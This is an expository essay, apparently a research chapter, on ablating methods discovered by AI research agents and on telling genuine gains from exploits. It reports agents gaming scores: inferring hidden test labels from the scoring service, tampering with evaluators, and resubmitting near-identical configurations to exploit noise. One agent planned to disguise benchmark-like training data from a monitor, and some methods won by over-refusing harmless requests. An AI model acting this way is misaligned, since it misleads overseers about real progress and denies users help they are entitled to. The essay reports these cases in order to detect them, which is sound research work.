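In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt argued that peer review rewards technical novelty, although many advances come from data preparation, extensive tuning or a better formulation of the problem. They wrote that researchers too often proposed many changes without a proper ablation, when sometimes only one of the changes was responsible for the improvement. They thought the field would often have learned more from the tuning details than from the architecture presented with them.

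In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO using the same four-version design as in the table above. The two algorithms differ in how they stop the model from changing too much in one update. But PPO's standard code also included details that TRPO's lacked, such as reward scaling and a declining learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without these details. They found that the details produced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

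Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim did a similar check the same year for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had reported large gains over older loss functions, but newer methods often used stronger networks or larger image representations, and some authors had tuned on the test set. When Musgrave and his coauthors used the same network, representation size and tuning procedure for every loss, most of the reported progress disappeared.

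These problems persist with much larger models. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tested ten optimizers for pretraining language models. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When the team tuned each optimizer separately, the advantage was smaller, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast. Also in 2025, Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues reevaluated language models trained to reason and found that sampling settings, prompt format and even hardware could noticeably change the scores. Under the same test conditions, many gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than first reported, while gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better.

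In the fair comparisons, some optimizers were still faster than AdamW, and fine-tuning still improved reasoning. But the reported size of a gain poorly predicted how much of it would remain, so a fair comparison is worth running even when an agent's improvement looks too large for tuning to explain.

### More training tokens in nanochat

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which most of the gain came with longer training. Five Claude-based agents, each responsible for one area such as data or architecture, improved a small nanochat model of depth 12. Each trial ran for at most 90 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Over 200 trials, the agents raised CORE from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a relative gain of 38.7%.

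| Stage | CORE | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.1618 | |
| Faster attention | 0.1695 | 0.0077 |
| More training tokens | 0.2029 | 0.0334 |
| Still more training tokens | 0.2241 | 0.0212 |
| Learnable bias on each output word | 0.2244 | 0.0003 |

Steps that added training tokens account for 87% of the rise. The new bias term accounts for about half a percent, far too little to distinguish from seed noise.

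Ning and colleagues describe the sequence as a discovery about the system. In the starting recipe, many layers attended only to a short window of recent text, and the code for this was slow on their hardware. An agent switched every layer to full-length attention, which ran faster, and later agents used the saved time for more training. On this account, the faster code partly explains the extra training tokens. The switch alone produced only a small gain, which may not come only from speed, because the switch also let those layers use more of the text. On hardware where short-window attention is already fast, the switch might not save any time.

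Whether the improvement counts as real depends on whether the experimenter holds training time and hardware equal or the number of tokens equal. The new recipe is better when training is limited to 90 minutes on eight GPUs. But to find out whether it helps the model learn more from each token, the experimenter should compare it with the starting recipe at the same number of tokens, and most of the gain might then disappear.

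The comparison also needs a run of the starting recipe that trains for as long as the 90-minute limit allows. In their main account, Ning and colleagues say the data target rose from 12 to 100 and then 130, although an appendix presents these numbers as ratios for different stages of training. If the main account is right, the final recipe trains on about 11 times as much data as the original. Faster attention alone probably wouldn't save enough time for that, so the starting recipe probably finished well before the limit. If so, training it for longer might have produced much of the gain.

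The image classification task is a simpler example of faster code. The agents reduced training time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds while keeping accuracy just above the required 96%. One change skipped most of the validation checks that the script ran only for its log. This saves time without affecting learning, and the original recipe could skip them too.

### Restricting the agent to tuning

In a restricted search, the experimenter reruns the whole search with one kind of change forbidden and compares the best results of the two searches. This control suits agents because they can start afresh with the same budget. It would be impractical with human researchers, who can't forget what they learned the first time.

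Zhong and colleagues used this control to test how much of their agents' improvement came from tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same eight GPUs and 12 hours, but could only run standard search algorithms over the hyperparameters already in the baseline's configuration. It could not change the loss, the architecture or the pretrained model. They did one restricted run and four unrestricted runs on each of six benchmarks. The percentages are improvements over the published baseline on a test set the agent never saw.

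| Benchmark | Did the source paper tune its baseline? | Unrestricted, average of four | Tuning only | Share recovered by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
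| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% | Gain too small to tell |

Tuning recovers nearly half of the gain on two benchmarks and little on three others. On CheMixHub and Mars-Bench, the unrestricted runs varied by only about a point, so a lucky run cannot explain the difference. The averages include the original runs, where the gains were 11.9% on CheMixHub and 46.4% on Mars-Bench.

Tuning did best on the two benchmarks whose source papers had used fixed hyperparameters. This makes sense because an untuned baseline leaves more to gain from tuning. With only five usable benchmarks, the match would occur by chance one time in ten. But ten of the 20 baselines in the full study had fixed hyperparameters, and the tuning-only test covered just two of them. Tuning's share of the gain on the other eight might therefore be larger than the small shares in the table.

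Tuning explains little of the gains, which is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come almost entirely from engineering tricks. Their restriction defines tuning narrowly, excluding ensembles, better pretrained models and new kinds of data augmentation. On Mars-Bench, the missing 42 points came mainly from a stronger model, which is neither tuning nor a new scientific idea.

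A second restricted search could separate the effect of the new idea from that of standard engineering changes by allowing all such changes and forbidding only the idea. PFDelta's four unrestricted runs happened to come close to this comparison. They improved the baseline by 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, and the agent discovered the new training objective in only two of them, presumably the best two. The other two still gained about 31%, far more than tuning alone. Roughly, tuning accounts for 5 points, other standard changes for another 26, and the new objective for 34. The runs differed in other ways too, so the four-version test above would give a more reliable estimate of the new objective's effect.

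### Restricting the training objective

Chen and colleagues used restricted search to test whether the improvement from their agents' methods against sycophancy came from the training data or from the objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. They ran three restricted searches with the same target model (Qwen3.5-2B), benchmarks and compute per method. Before training, an automatic check rejected any proposal that broke the restriction.

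In the most restricted search, agents could only fine-tune on the unaltered text of existing public datasets. In the second, they were still limited to plain fine-tuning but could also write templates, generate synthetic examples and sample answers from the target model. The third also allowed a KL term, which trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than a single example answer. All three searches prohibited preference optimization, reinforcement learning and activation steering.

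| What the agents could use | Headroom closed, combined score | On the feedback benchmark | On the ELEPHANT benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuning plus a KL term, any permitted data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. Freedom to construct data didn't help on its own, but adding the KL term closed about two thirds of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the unrestricted search.

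The conclusion holds more strongly for some benchmarks than for others. Fine-tuning on public data achieved 61% of the unrestricted improvement on the feedback benchmark, but less than 5% on ELEPHANT, which measures social forms of sycophancy such as excessive validation. The combined score is a geometric mean, so the near-zero result on ELEPHANT pulls it down. The objective seems to matter for ELEPHANT, but someone who only wants to reduce sycophantic feedback could get most of the benefit from fine-tuning on public data, which is much simpler.

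Each row also comes from a single search. The difference between 26.4% and 4.5% is large, but the 7.7-point gap between the unrestricted search and the one with a KL term could easily be chance, given how much Chen and colleagues' results varied when they repeated a search. They attribute the 7.7-point gap mainly to activation steering, which 74% of the unrestricted methods used. This explanation is plausible because the winning unrestricted method also used steering, but confirming it would take several more searches. They also compared these methods only on the benchmarks the agents optimized, not on the held-out benchmark or in Petri audits, so the advantage of the more complex objectives may not carry over to those tests.

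The two plain fine-tuning searches show a further limitation. Agents with free choice of data could have used the same public datasets as the more restricted agents, so their best possible method was at least as good. They also proposed more methods than any other group, yet they reached only 4.5%, compared with 6.0% for the restricted agents. The difference may be due to chance, but either way, the best method a search finds can be worse than the best method its rules allow. A low result after restriction is therefore evidence that agents did not find a good alternative, but one may still exist.

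Restrictions can also steer the agents. The briefing for the KL search named the one extra mechanism the agents could use, and 84% of the methods that passed the capability checks used it. Some of the benefit may have come from the briefing pointing the agents towards a productive idea, which an unannounced restriction would not have done.

### Why removing a component can give a different answer

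Leave-one-out measures how much one particular method depends on a component, whereas restricted search measures how well the agents can do without that kind of component:

restricted-search effect = best score with everything allowed − best score with that kind of change forbidden

The two tests could give very different results for the winning sycophancy method. The method takes a copy of the target model, steers its internal states away from sycophancy, and trains the target to match this improved teacher. Without steering, the teacher is just the original model. If teacher and student also get the same prompts, they already match before training, so removing steering could eliminate the entire 26.4%. But agents that could not use steering found methods that closed 18.7%, so the restricted-search effect is only 7.7 points. The winning method therefore needs steering, but a new method against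 sycophancy may not.

Conversely, a component can help the agents find a good method and then become redundant. For example, the agents might use steering to learn which kinds of examples reduce sycophancy, then build those examples directly. Removing steering from the final method would not hurt performance, but agents that never had it might not have found the examples.

Restricted search also takes far more compute than leave-one-out, because every run is a complete search. It is therefore most useful when nearly all the leading methods share a kind of change, such as preference optimization against power seeking, so the leaderboard has few methods without it for comparison.

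## Finding an exploit among harmless components

An exploit is a component that raises the score without doing the task that the score should measure. It can repeat its effect on new seeds and beat a well-tuned baseline. Leave-one-out ablation ranks a strong exploit among the most valuable parts of a method because removing it causes a large drop in the score, just as removing a genuine improvement would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a second measurement that the exploit can't raise and must check what information the component uses.

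### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

Wen and colleagues also built mathematics and coding versions of their task, in which the student judges whether a proposed solution is correct. They tried to remove patterns that would give the labels away. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level of the coding problems, so difficulty alone doesn't help to predict the label. The agents found other shortcuts:

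- In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem is often the correct one.
- In coding, agents grouped the solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. Wen and colleagues had used several models precisely to avoid a bias towards one model's style.
- Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gives the labels without using the weak teacher or the strong student.
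- Agents inferred the labels of a few test examples from the way the scoring service responded to changes in their predictions.

Nobody on the team had predicted these exploits, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The team therefore used only the chat task for the main search.

Most of these shortcuts would be sensible in another setting. Choosing the most common answer is a standard technique, and programmers test code by running it. The shortcuts are exploits here because they work without the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge, and the task stands in for supervising a model whose work people can't easily check.

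Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring methods based on shortcuts in the mathematics and coding datasets also did well on out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differs from the training data. In mathematics, the training problems came from the DAPO-Math-17K collection and the test problems from AIME, an American competition. In coding, the test problems were harder than the training problems.

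The likely reason is that the candidate solutions to the new problems were produced in the same way as before. If the same language models wrote the solutions in both sets, each model's style would still identify it, and the most frequent answer would still often be right. An out-of-distribution test can detect a shortcut only if it changes the pattern the shortcut relies on. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, but even a new dataset could preserve the pattern if it was built in the same way.

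### Removing, measuring and reading the inputs

An experimenter can search for exploits in three steps:

1. Remove each component from the full method in turn.
2. Score every version on the hill-climbing score and on an independent measure, which the suspected exploit shouldn't be able to raise.
3. Trace what each influential component uses as input, and ask whether that information would be available and relevant in real use.

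Suppose an agent's coding method has a PGR of 0.80. The experimenter suspects that it recognizes the authors of the solutions, so a single language model rewrites every solution in one style. After checking that each program still works or fails as before, the experimenter scores all the versions again. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | PGR on original solutions | PGR on rewritten solutions |
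|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Without confidence weighting | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Without grouping by style | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Without averaging over seeds | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Grouping by style contributes 0.46 on the original solutions and nothing on the rewritten ones. Confidence weighting contributes much less on the originals, but its benefit remains after rewriting. A user who kept only the component with the largest leave-one-out effect on the original solutions would keep grouping by style, which is the exploit, and discard confidence weighting, which is the most useful part of the method.

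The grouping's inputs show that it is an exploit. It uses features such as variable names and comments, which help to identify a program's author but have little to do with whether the program works. The table alone doesn't prove that the grouping is an exploit, because a legitimate component can also fail to transfer to new data.

Sometimes no single component contains the shortcut. A student model could learn to recognize the programs' authors during ordinary fine-tuning, without any explicit grouping. One way to test for this is to show the student only the proposed solution, without the problem. If it judges programs just as accurately, it is probably relying on style.

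*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) automated part of the search for suspicious inputs. Its agents tried to improve three small machine-learning programs, for credit risk, image classification and sentiment analysis. The system logged every file that the training code read, checked whether the agent had altered the evaluation code, and compared the reported score with one from a trusted evaluator.

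A mismatch between the two scores did not by itself prove cheating, because the scores also differed in 11 of 240 control runs in which the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen therefore counted a run as compromised only if they also found an altered evaluator or a forbidden file access.

Scripted attacks also showed that these two kinds of cheating need separate defences. Each attack succeeded every time unless its own defence was in place, so protecting the evaluator didn't stop the training code from reading the test data, nor did blocking the test data stop an agent from altering the evaluator.

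Without scripted attacks, agents tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. That rate is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in general. Two kinds of agent used each language model, and the rate was 0.5 with both models, so perhaps one kind always edited the evaluator and the other never did.

File logs would reveal an agent that reads hidden labels, but not one that uses the most-frequent-answer shortcut. An agent has a legitimate reason to open the file of proposed solutions, and the log doesn't show what the agent does with them.

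### Shuffling the weak labels

In a negative control, the experimenter replaces an input with an uninformative version and checks whether the benefit disappears. For a weak-to-strong method, the experimenter can shuffle the teacher's labels among the training examples, keeping each label paired with its confidence. The method still receives the same set of labels and confidences, but they are now unrelated to the examples. If the PGR stays the same, the gain doesn't come from weak supervision.

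A method that depends entirely on the labels should score below zero when they are shuffled. If the teacher has 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a student that learns nothing useful from shuffled labels will be right about 50% of the time, for a PGR of −0.5. A method that still scores 0.2 after shuffling is therefore getting a good deal of information from somewhere else, even though its score is low.

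Adding random errors to the labels is a much weaker control than shuffling them completely. Burns and colleagues made synthetic labels with the same error rate as a real weak model but placed the errors at random. The student often kept improving throughout training, because it could learn from the correct labels without reproducing the random errors. A method that tolerates noisy labels may therefore still depend on them, so the shuffle has to be complete and come before any step that uses the labels, including filtering and choosing settings.

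A method that still performs well when the teacher's labels are shuffled does not necessarily contain an exploit. EM Posterior, an agent-designed method with a PGR of 0.78, starts from the strong model's own judgments and estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is. If the labels are shuffled, it should learn to ignore them and rely on the strong model. Wen and colleagues allowed this because they wanted methods that draw out knowledge already in the strong model, with or without the teacher's help. The experimenter still has to find out whether the information left after shuffling comes from the strong model or from a shortcut.

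Shuffling the teacher's labels would give an especially confusing result for the truth probe method, which scored 0.93. The probe separates likely true answers from likely false ones, but it uses the teacher's labels to determine which group is which. With shuffled labels, that choice is random. The method then favours training examples whose labels agree with the probe, which largely replaces the shuffled labels with the probe's. About half of the shuffled labels will agree by chance, and if disagreeing examples get a tenth of the weight, about 91% of the resampled training set will have the probe's labels.

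Suppose the probe is 75% accurate when it is the right way round, and the student roughly matches it. With the same teacher and ceiling as before, the PGR after shuffling would be about 0.75 if the coin flip oriented the probe correctly and −1.75 if it didn't. From a single shuffle, the experimenter could conclude either that the labels don't matter at all or that they are essential. The experimenter should shuffle several times and report each result, because the average of −0.5 would hide the split between the two outcomes.

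In this example, the method would need the teacher mainly to orient the probe. If the teacher's errors were unrelated to the probe's, about 400 labels would be enough to choose the right orientation 98% of the time. The method would still use weak supervision, but much less than its description suggests.

An exploit can also lose its gain when the teacher's labels are shuffled, which makes it look legitimate. Running the programs or inferring labels from the scoring service would work just as well with shuffled labels. But an agent that groups solutions by author might use the teacher's labels to work out which authors are reliable. Shuffling would then remove the gain, even though the method scores solutions by who wrote them. The experimenter would need the rewritten solutions to expose this exploit.

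### Random rewards in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have run a similar control on reinforcement learning for mathematics, where a model normally gets a reward for a correct final answer. *Spurious Rewards* reports that correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right.

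Researchers still disagree about why random rewards produced a gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes three explanations. The first is that the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that may amplify habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The second is that the model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third is that a strong enough model may improve under random rewards for other reasons. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help even Qwen models and sometimes harmed them.

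*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested problems that the model could not have memorized and found steady improvement only with correct rewards. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, apparently because the model learned the answer format. This supports memorization as an explanation for much of the original gain, though it doesn't rule out the others. Experimenters who run a negative control on an agent's method should likewise use both the agent's benchmark and new data, because the same component can look useless on one and essential on the other.

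*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the problems as well as the rewards. An OLMo-2 model was trained on random strings of tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions gave sharply different results, although neither contained a problem to solve. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect the results even when the researcher considers it incidental.

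### When refusing more raises the score

A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. This over-refusal makes it less useful without making it any better at recognizing harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues measured the advantage in an experiment with Phi-4-mini. Three teams of agents each tried to reduce jailbreaks, with a different benchmark as each team's only score. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed far more headroom:

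| Benchmark | Rejected for over-refusal | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1% | 28.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.2% | 43.1% |

Compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 0.06, against a required minimum of 0.58. Combining scores from several jailbreak benchmarks with a geometric mean would not prevent this, because refusing more requests raises all of the scores.

Over-refusal is a side effect that need not come from a single component, since several families of training examples might each make the model slightly more cautious. An ablation should therefore record each version's refusal rate on harmless requests alongside its safety score. The methods compared in these results may differ in more than their refusal rates. A direct test would take one rejected method, add training examples of helpful answers to harmless requests until compliance returned to normal, and measure how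 much of the headroom the method still closed.

The same problem appeared in a larger experiment, where twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in GLM-4-32B. The score, based on Petri audits, combined the number of behaviours that improved with how much of the possible improvement was achieved on them. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for over-refusal. The best accepted submission scored 21.61. The rejected model was safer on nine of the ten behaviours.

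A Claude model graded over-refusal from 1 to 10, and the rejected submission averaged 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model. The difference matters more than its size suggests, because most conversations in the audit were adversarial and gave the trained model few chances to refuse a harmless request. An average of 1.87 could mean that it was over-cautious (a grade of 5) in about 22% of conversations, or that it flatly refused harmless requests (a grade of 10) in about 10%.

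Of the 73 submissions that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 failed the over-refusal check, including every one that scored higher than the accepted winner. The winner barely passed, with an average of 1.05 and the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. Some of its score of 21.61 might therefore also come from refusing more, which an ablation would need to check.

On Qwen2.5-72B, over-refusal mattered less to the top scores. The best accepted submission scored 38.66, and the best submission rejected for over-refusal alone scored 42.81. Four others scored higher, up to 54.42, but they also got worse at school mathematics. Agents therefore found most of the available improvement on this model without a measurable increase in refusals.

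Chen and colleagues anticipated over-refusal and other ways to look safe, such as producing incoherent text or recognizing the audit as a test, and included a check for each. Such checks are efficient, but the weak-to-strong study shows that agents also find exploits nobody thought to check for, so someone still has to read the inputs.

### Training data that resembles a test

Some components are hard to classify even after you read their inputs. Chen and colleagues flagged ten methods for cheating because their training data copied a benchmark's format. In one case, the agent planned to describe its formatting exercises as generic so that the monitor wouldn't notice their resemblance to IFEval, an instruction-following test.

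The winning deception method, which Chen and colleagues did not flag, also includes exercises in following format instructions. Its mini-paper cites IFEval as the source of this type of exercise but states that the method neither uses nor imitates benchmark items. The exercises may help the model follow instructions in general, or they may mainly preserve its performance on the kinds of instructions IFEval tests. Either effect would protect the score, because IFEval is one of the tests that can disqualify a method.

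The protection from the exercises probably matters, because the method's IFEval score fell by roughly 10 to 12 points and the capability check only detects drops larger than about 11 to 13. Without the exercises, the method might have failed the check.

An experimenter could find out what the exercises do by removing them and measuring scores on both IFEval and another instruction-following test with different kinds of instruction. If both scores fall, the exercises protect a general ability, but if only the IFEval score falls, they protect just that score, whatever the agent intended.

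### Exploits that leave-one-out misses

When a method contains two exploits, each can hide the effect of removing the other. Suppose a coding method gets labels both by running the programs and by recognizing their authors. If the experimenter removes one exploit, the other still supplies most of the labels, so the score barely changes. Both exploits then look harmless, as with any redundant pair. An experimenter who reads the inputs only of components with large effects won't inspect either one.

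The experimenter can read the inputs of every component and remove all the suspicious components together. The experimenter can also leave the method intact and block the information it may be exploiting, by preventing it from running programs and giving it solutions rewritten in one style. Shuffling the weak labels is another useful check, because the method can still run the programs and so will keep much of its score.

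An exploit can also be in the submission procedure, where removing components can't expose it. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies logs of automated research, describes a run in which agents taught a model artificial concepts. The researcher in charge was very familiar with the task and thought the run had gone well. But one agent had submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations in a row, hoping noise would give one of them a high score. The team discovered this by copying the agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy about its goal.

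Every component of a method may be legitimate if the agent gained its advantage by submitting repeatedly, or by inferring test labels from the scoring service and saving them in a file of predictions outside the training code. To remove both advantages, the experimenter can retrain the method from its code, without any saved predictions, and score it once on new examples. The experimenter can then check the submission log to see how the agent obtained the original score.

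## Whether a component still helps on new data and larger models

A component can legitimately help in one setting and be useless in another. Averaging over both orders of the two replies can improve judgments on the weak-to-strong chat task, so it isn't an exploit. But the benefit depends on having two replies to compare, as in the setting where the agent selected it, and the mathematics and coding tasks present only one solution.

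An exploit doesn't do the task even in its own setting, unlike a component that helps only in that setting. To tell them apart, an experimenter can block the suspected shortcut and test the component on fresh examples from the original setting, where a setting-specific component should still help. Testing on new tasks is not enough, because both can fail there and some shortcuts pass out-of-distribution tests.

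The agent kept each component for its effect on the search tasks, so ablations on those tasks will rarely reveal that a component helps only in that setting. The experimenter should therefore score every ablated version on held-out tasks as well. Held-out scores can also reveal a component that raises the search score but lowers performance elsewhere, which extra runs on the search tasks would never show.

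### Two discovered algorithms for games

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on both kinds of task in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, starting more often from high-scoring versions. The programs compute strategies for games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. They are scored by exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the other players' strategies. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

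The first search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which plays a game against itself for many iterations. At each decision, CFR records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then favours actions with high accumulated regret, and it outputs an average of the strategies from all iterations. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the program accumulates regret, turns it into a strategy and averages the strategies. The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR).

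The second search concerned policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds a population of strategies for each player. In each round, a solver chooses a mixture of the existing strategies, and PSRO adds the best response to that mixture. AlphaEvolve rewrote the solver and produced SHOR-PSRO (Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret PSRO), which uses one solver to grow the population and another to compute the final strategy.

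Both searches used the same four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and five-sided Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues then tested the finished algorithms on 14 other games. Eleven belong to the same families as the training games, for example Liar's Dice with six-sided dice. The other three are Colonel Blotto and two sizes of Battleship. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability of the CFR variants in 15 of the 18 games, and SHOR-PSRO ranked first in its own comparison in 12.

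For each ablation, they scored every game as follows:

score = log₁₀(exploitability of the full algorithm) − log₁₀(exploitability of the ablated algorithm)

A positive score means the simplified algorithm is better. If removing a component cuts exploitability from 0.010 to 0.005, the score is +0.30. If exploitability rises tenfold, the score is −1.

They combined the games' scores with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps one unusual game from dominating the result. But with only four training games, the training figure is the average of just two games' scores.

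### Three components that VAD-CFR needs

The ablations of VAD-CFR tested five components:

- **Warm start:** leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.
- **Asymmetric discounting:** keeps nearly all of an action's accumulated positive regret from one iteration to the next, but at most half of its negative regret, so an action that did badly early on can quickly return.
- **Optimistic prediction:** gives extra weight to the latest regrets, as a forecast of the next ones, and favours high-regret actions more strongly than usual.
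- **Volatility tracking:** discounts old regret faster when recent regrets are large.
- **Boost:** multiplies each new positive regret by 1.1.

| Component removed | Training games | Test games | Test exploitability relative to VAD-CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | −5.256 | −2.003 | 100 times |
| Asymmetric discounting | −4.192 | −1.065 | 12 times |
| Optimistic prediction | −7.029 | −0.905 | 8 times |
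| Boost | −0.954 | −0.204 | 1.6 times |
| Volatility tracking | −0.842 | −0.029 | 1.07 times |

The first three components are clearly necessary on both sets of games. Volatility tracking, which gave the algorithm its name, is the best example of a component whose benefit depends on the setting. Removing it makes exploitability about seven times as high on the training games but only 7% higher on the test games. Li and colleagues also call the boost's effect on the test games marginal, though removing it raises exploitability by 60%, which may matter to some users.

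Taking the logarithm of exploitability can make differences look more important than they are. Removing optimistic prediction raises exploitability on the training games about ten-million-fold, which is only possible because the full algorithm's exploitability is extremely close to zero on some of those games. A player might never notice the difference between two nearly perfect strategies.

Li and colleagues then built a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR (Warm-started Optimistic Predictive CFR), from the three necessary components. Its exploitability was about six times as high on the training games used for the search (a score of −0.802) and 24% lower on the test games (+0.119). No single removal had improved the test score, so an experimenter using only leave-one-out would have concluded that every component helped at least a little.

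The training scores suggest that volatility tracking and the boost depend on each other. Removing only one of them lowers the score by 0.84 or 0.95, depending on which is removed, while WOP-CFR, which has neither, scores only 0.80 lower. On the test games, the effects of removing each one separately add up to −0.233, but WOP-CFR improves by 0.119.

An interaction between the two is one explanation, but WOP-CFR also leaves out parts that none of the five ablations isolates. In the published code, VAD-CFR adjusts each strategy's weight in the average in three ways based on the size of the current regrets, and it limits how negative an action's regret can become. WOP-CFR drops the limit and weights each strategy by the square of the iteration number, regardless of the regrets. The simpler averaging alone might explain the improvement on new games. Running VAD-CFR with only its averaging weights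 replaced by these simpler ones would test this.

### Small harms in SHOR-PSRO

The ablations of SHOR-PSRO did find individual components that harmed generalization, though only slightly:

| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regret matching, the solver's main update rule | −2.292 | −1.268 |
| Use the evaluation solver for training too | −0.584 | −0.541 |
| Stop increasing solver steps as the population grows | −0.070 | −0.031 |
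| Remove gain normalization | +0.012 | −0.017 |
| Remove momentum | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| Remove the diversity bonus | −0.015 | +0.012 |
| Keep settings fixed instead of changing them over time | −0.104 | +0.016 |
| Remove the pull towards the best single strategy | −0.069 | +0.020 |
| Use the training solver for evaluation too | +0.224 | +0.021 |

The last four changes each lower exploitability on the test games by 3% to 5%. Li and colleagues describe the changing settings and the pull towards the best single strategy as overfitted. Both help on the training games and hurt on the others, which fits that description, but the effects are small and come from one collection of 14 games. New seeds would not change the results, because the algorithms contain no randomness and exploitability is computed exactly. Only tests on more games can reduce the uncertainty about whether the effects would go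 in the same direction on another collection.

Replacing the separate evaluation solver also improves the training score, by 0.224. The search may have kept this component because it optimized a different score. AlphaEvolve selected on exploitability itself, without the logarithm, and Li and colleagues chose the final algorithms by the average over the four games. The games with the highest exploitability matter most in such an average. Lowering one game from 0.10 to 0.09 outweighs letting another rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, but the logarithmic score treats the second change as far larger. An ablation should therefore also report the exact score that the agent optimized, because a component that improved that score can look like a mistake when measured by another.

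The simplified version, PM-PSRO (Projection Matching PSRO), scored −0.038 on the training games and +0.059 on the test games. The test score means 13% lower exploitability.

In both searches, about one prompt in five instructed the language model to focus on simplifying the code instead of adding functions. These prompts didn't produce either of the simpler algorithms, perhaps because the model still had to find simplifications that scored well on the four training games.

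### Choosing the held-out tasks

Testing a component on held-out tasks can show that it depends on some condition only if the tasks vary that condition. The warm start in VAD-CFR works well across games, but Li and colleagues measured exploitability after 1,000 iterations, and the warm start leaves the first 500 out of the average strategy. A user who stops after 400 iterations would have no average strategy. An experimenter has to vary the number of iterations as well as the game to find out whether the warm start needs a long run.

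Averaging scores across tasks can also hide a failure. Only three of the 14 test games come from new families. If a component failed badly on those three and nowhere else, the interquartile mean would discard all three scores. The component might then appear to work everywhere, so the experimenter should report new families separately.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to measure the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search, but with different data. A model that lies under pressure fails by a different mechanism from one that lies because it was told to, so a remedy for the first may not help with the second. Their held-out benchmarks change the scenario, the subject or the format of the task. The one for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, moves to an agent that uses tools. Ablations benefit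 from several held-out tasks that each change only one of these things. If a component stops helping only when the format changes, the experimenter knows that it depends on the format.

A component can also look specific to one benchmark by chance. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search over 63 variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. The best variant overall raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 26.7% to 43.3%, while other variants did best on AIME 2024 and on AMC, another competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to five more correct answers. With so many variants and so few problems, different benchmarks could easily have different winners even if none of the variants were specialized. Before calling a component setting-specific, the experimenter should check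 that its effects on two tasks differ by more than the noise.

### Whole methods on new datasets and models

Most evidence on transfer concerns whole methods. Wen and colleagues took two methods from chat and tried them on mathematics and coding. The agents' best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions (the answers it gives before any training on the task), which were much less accurate for code.

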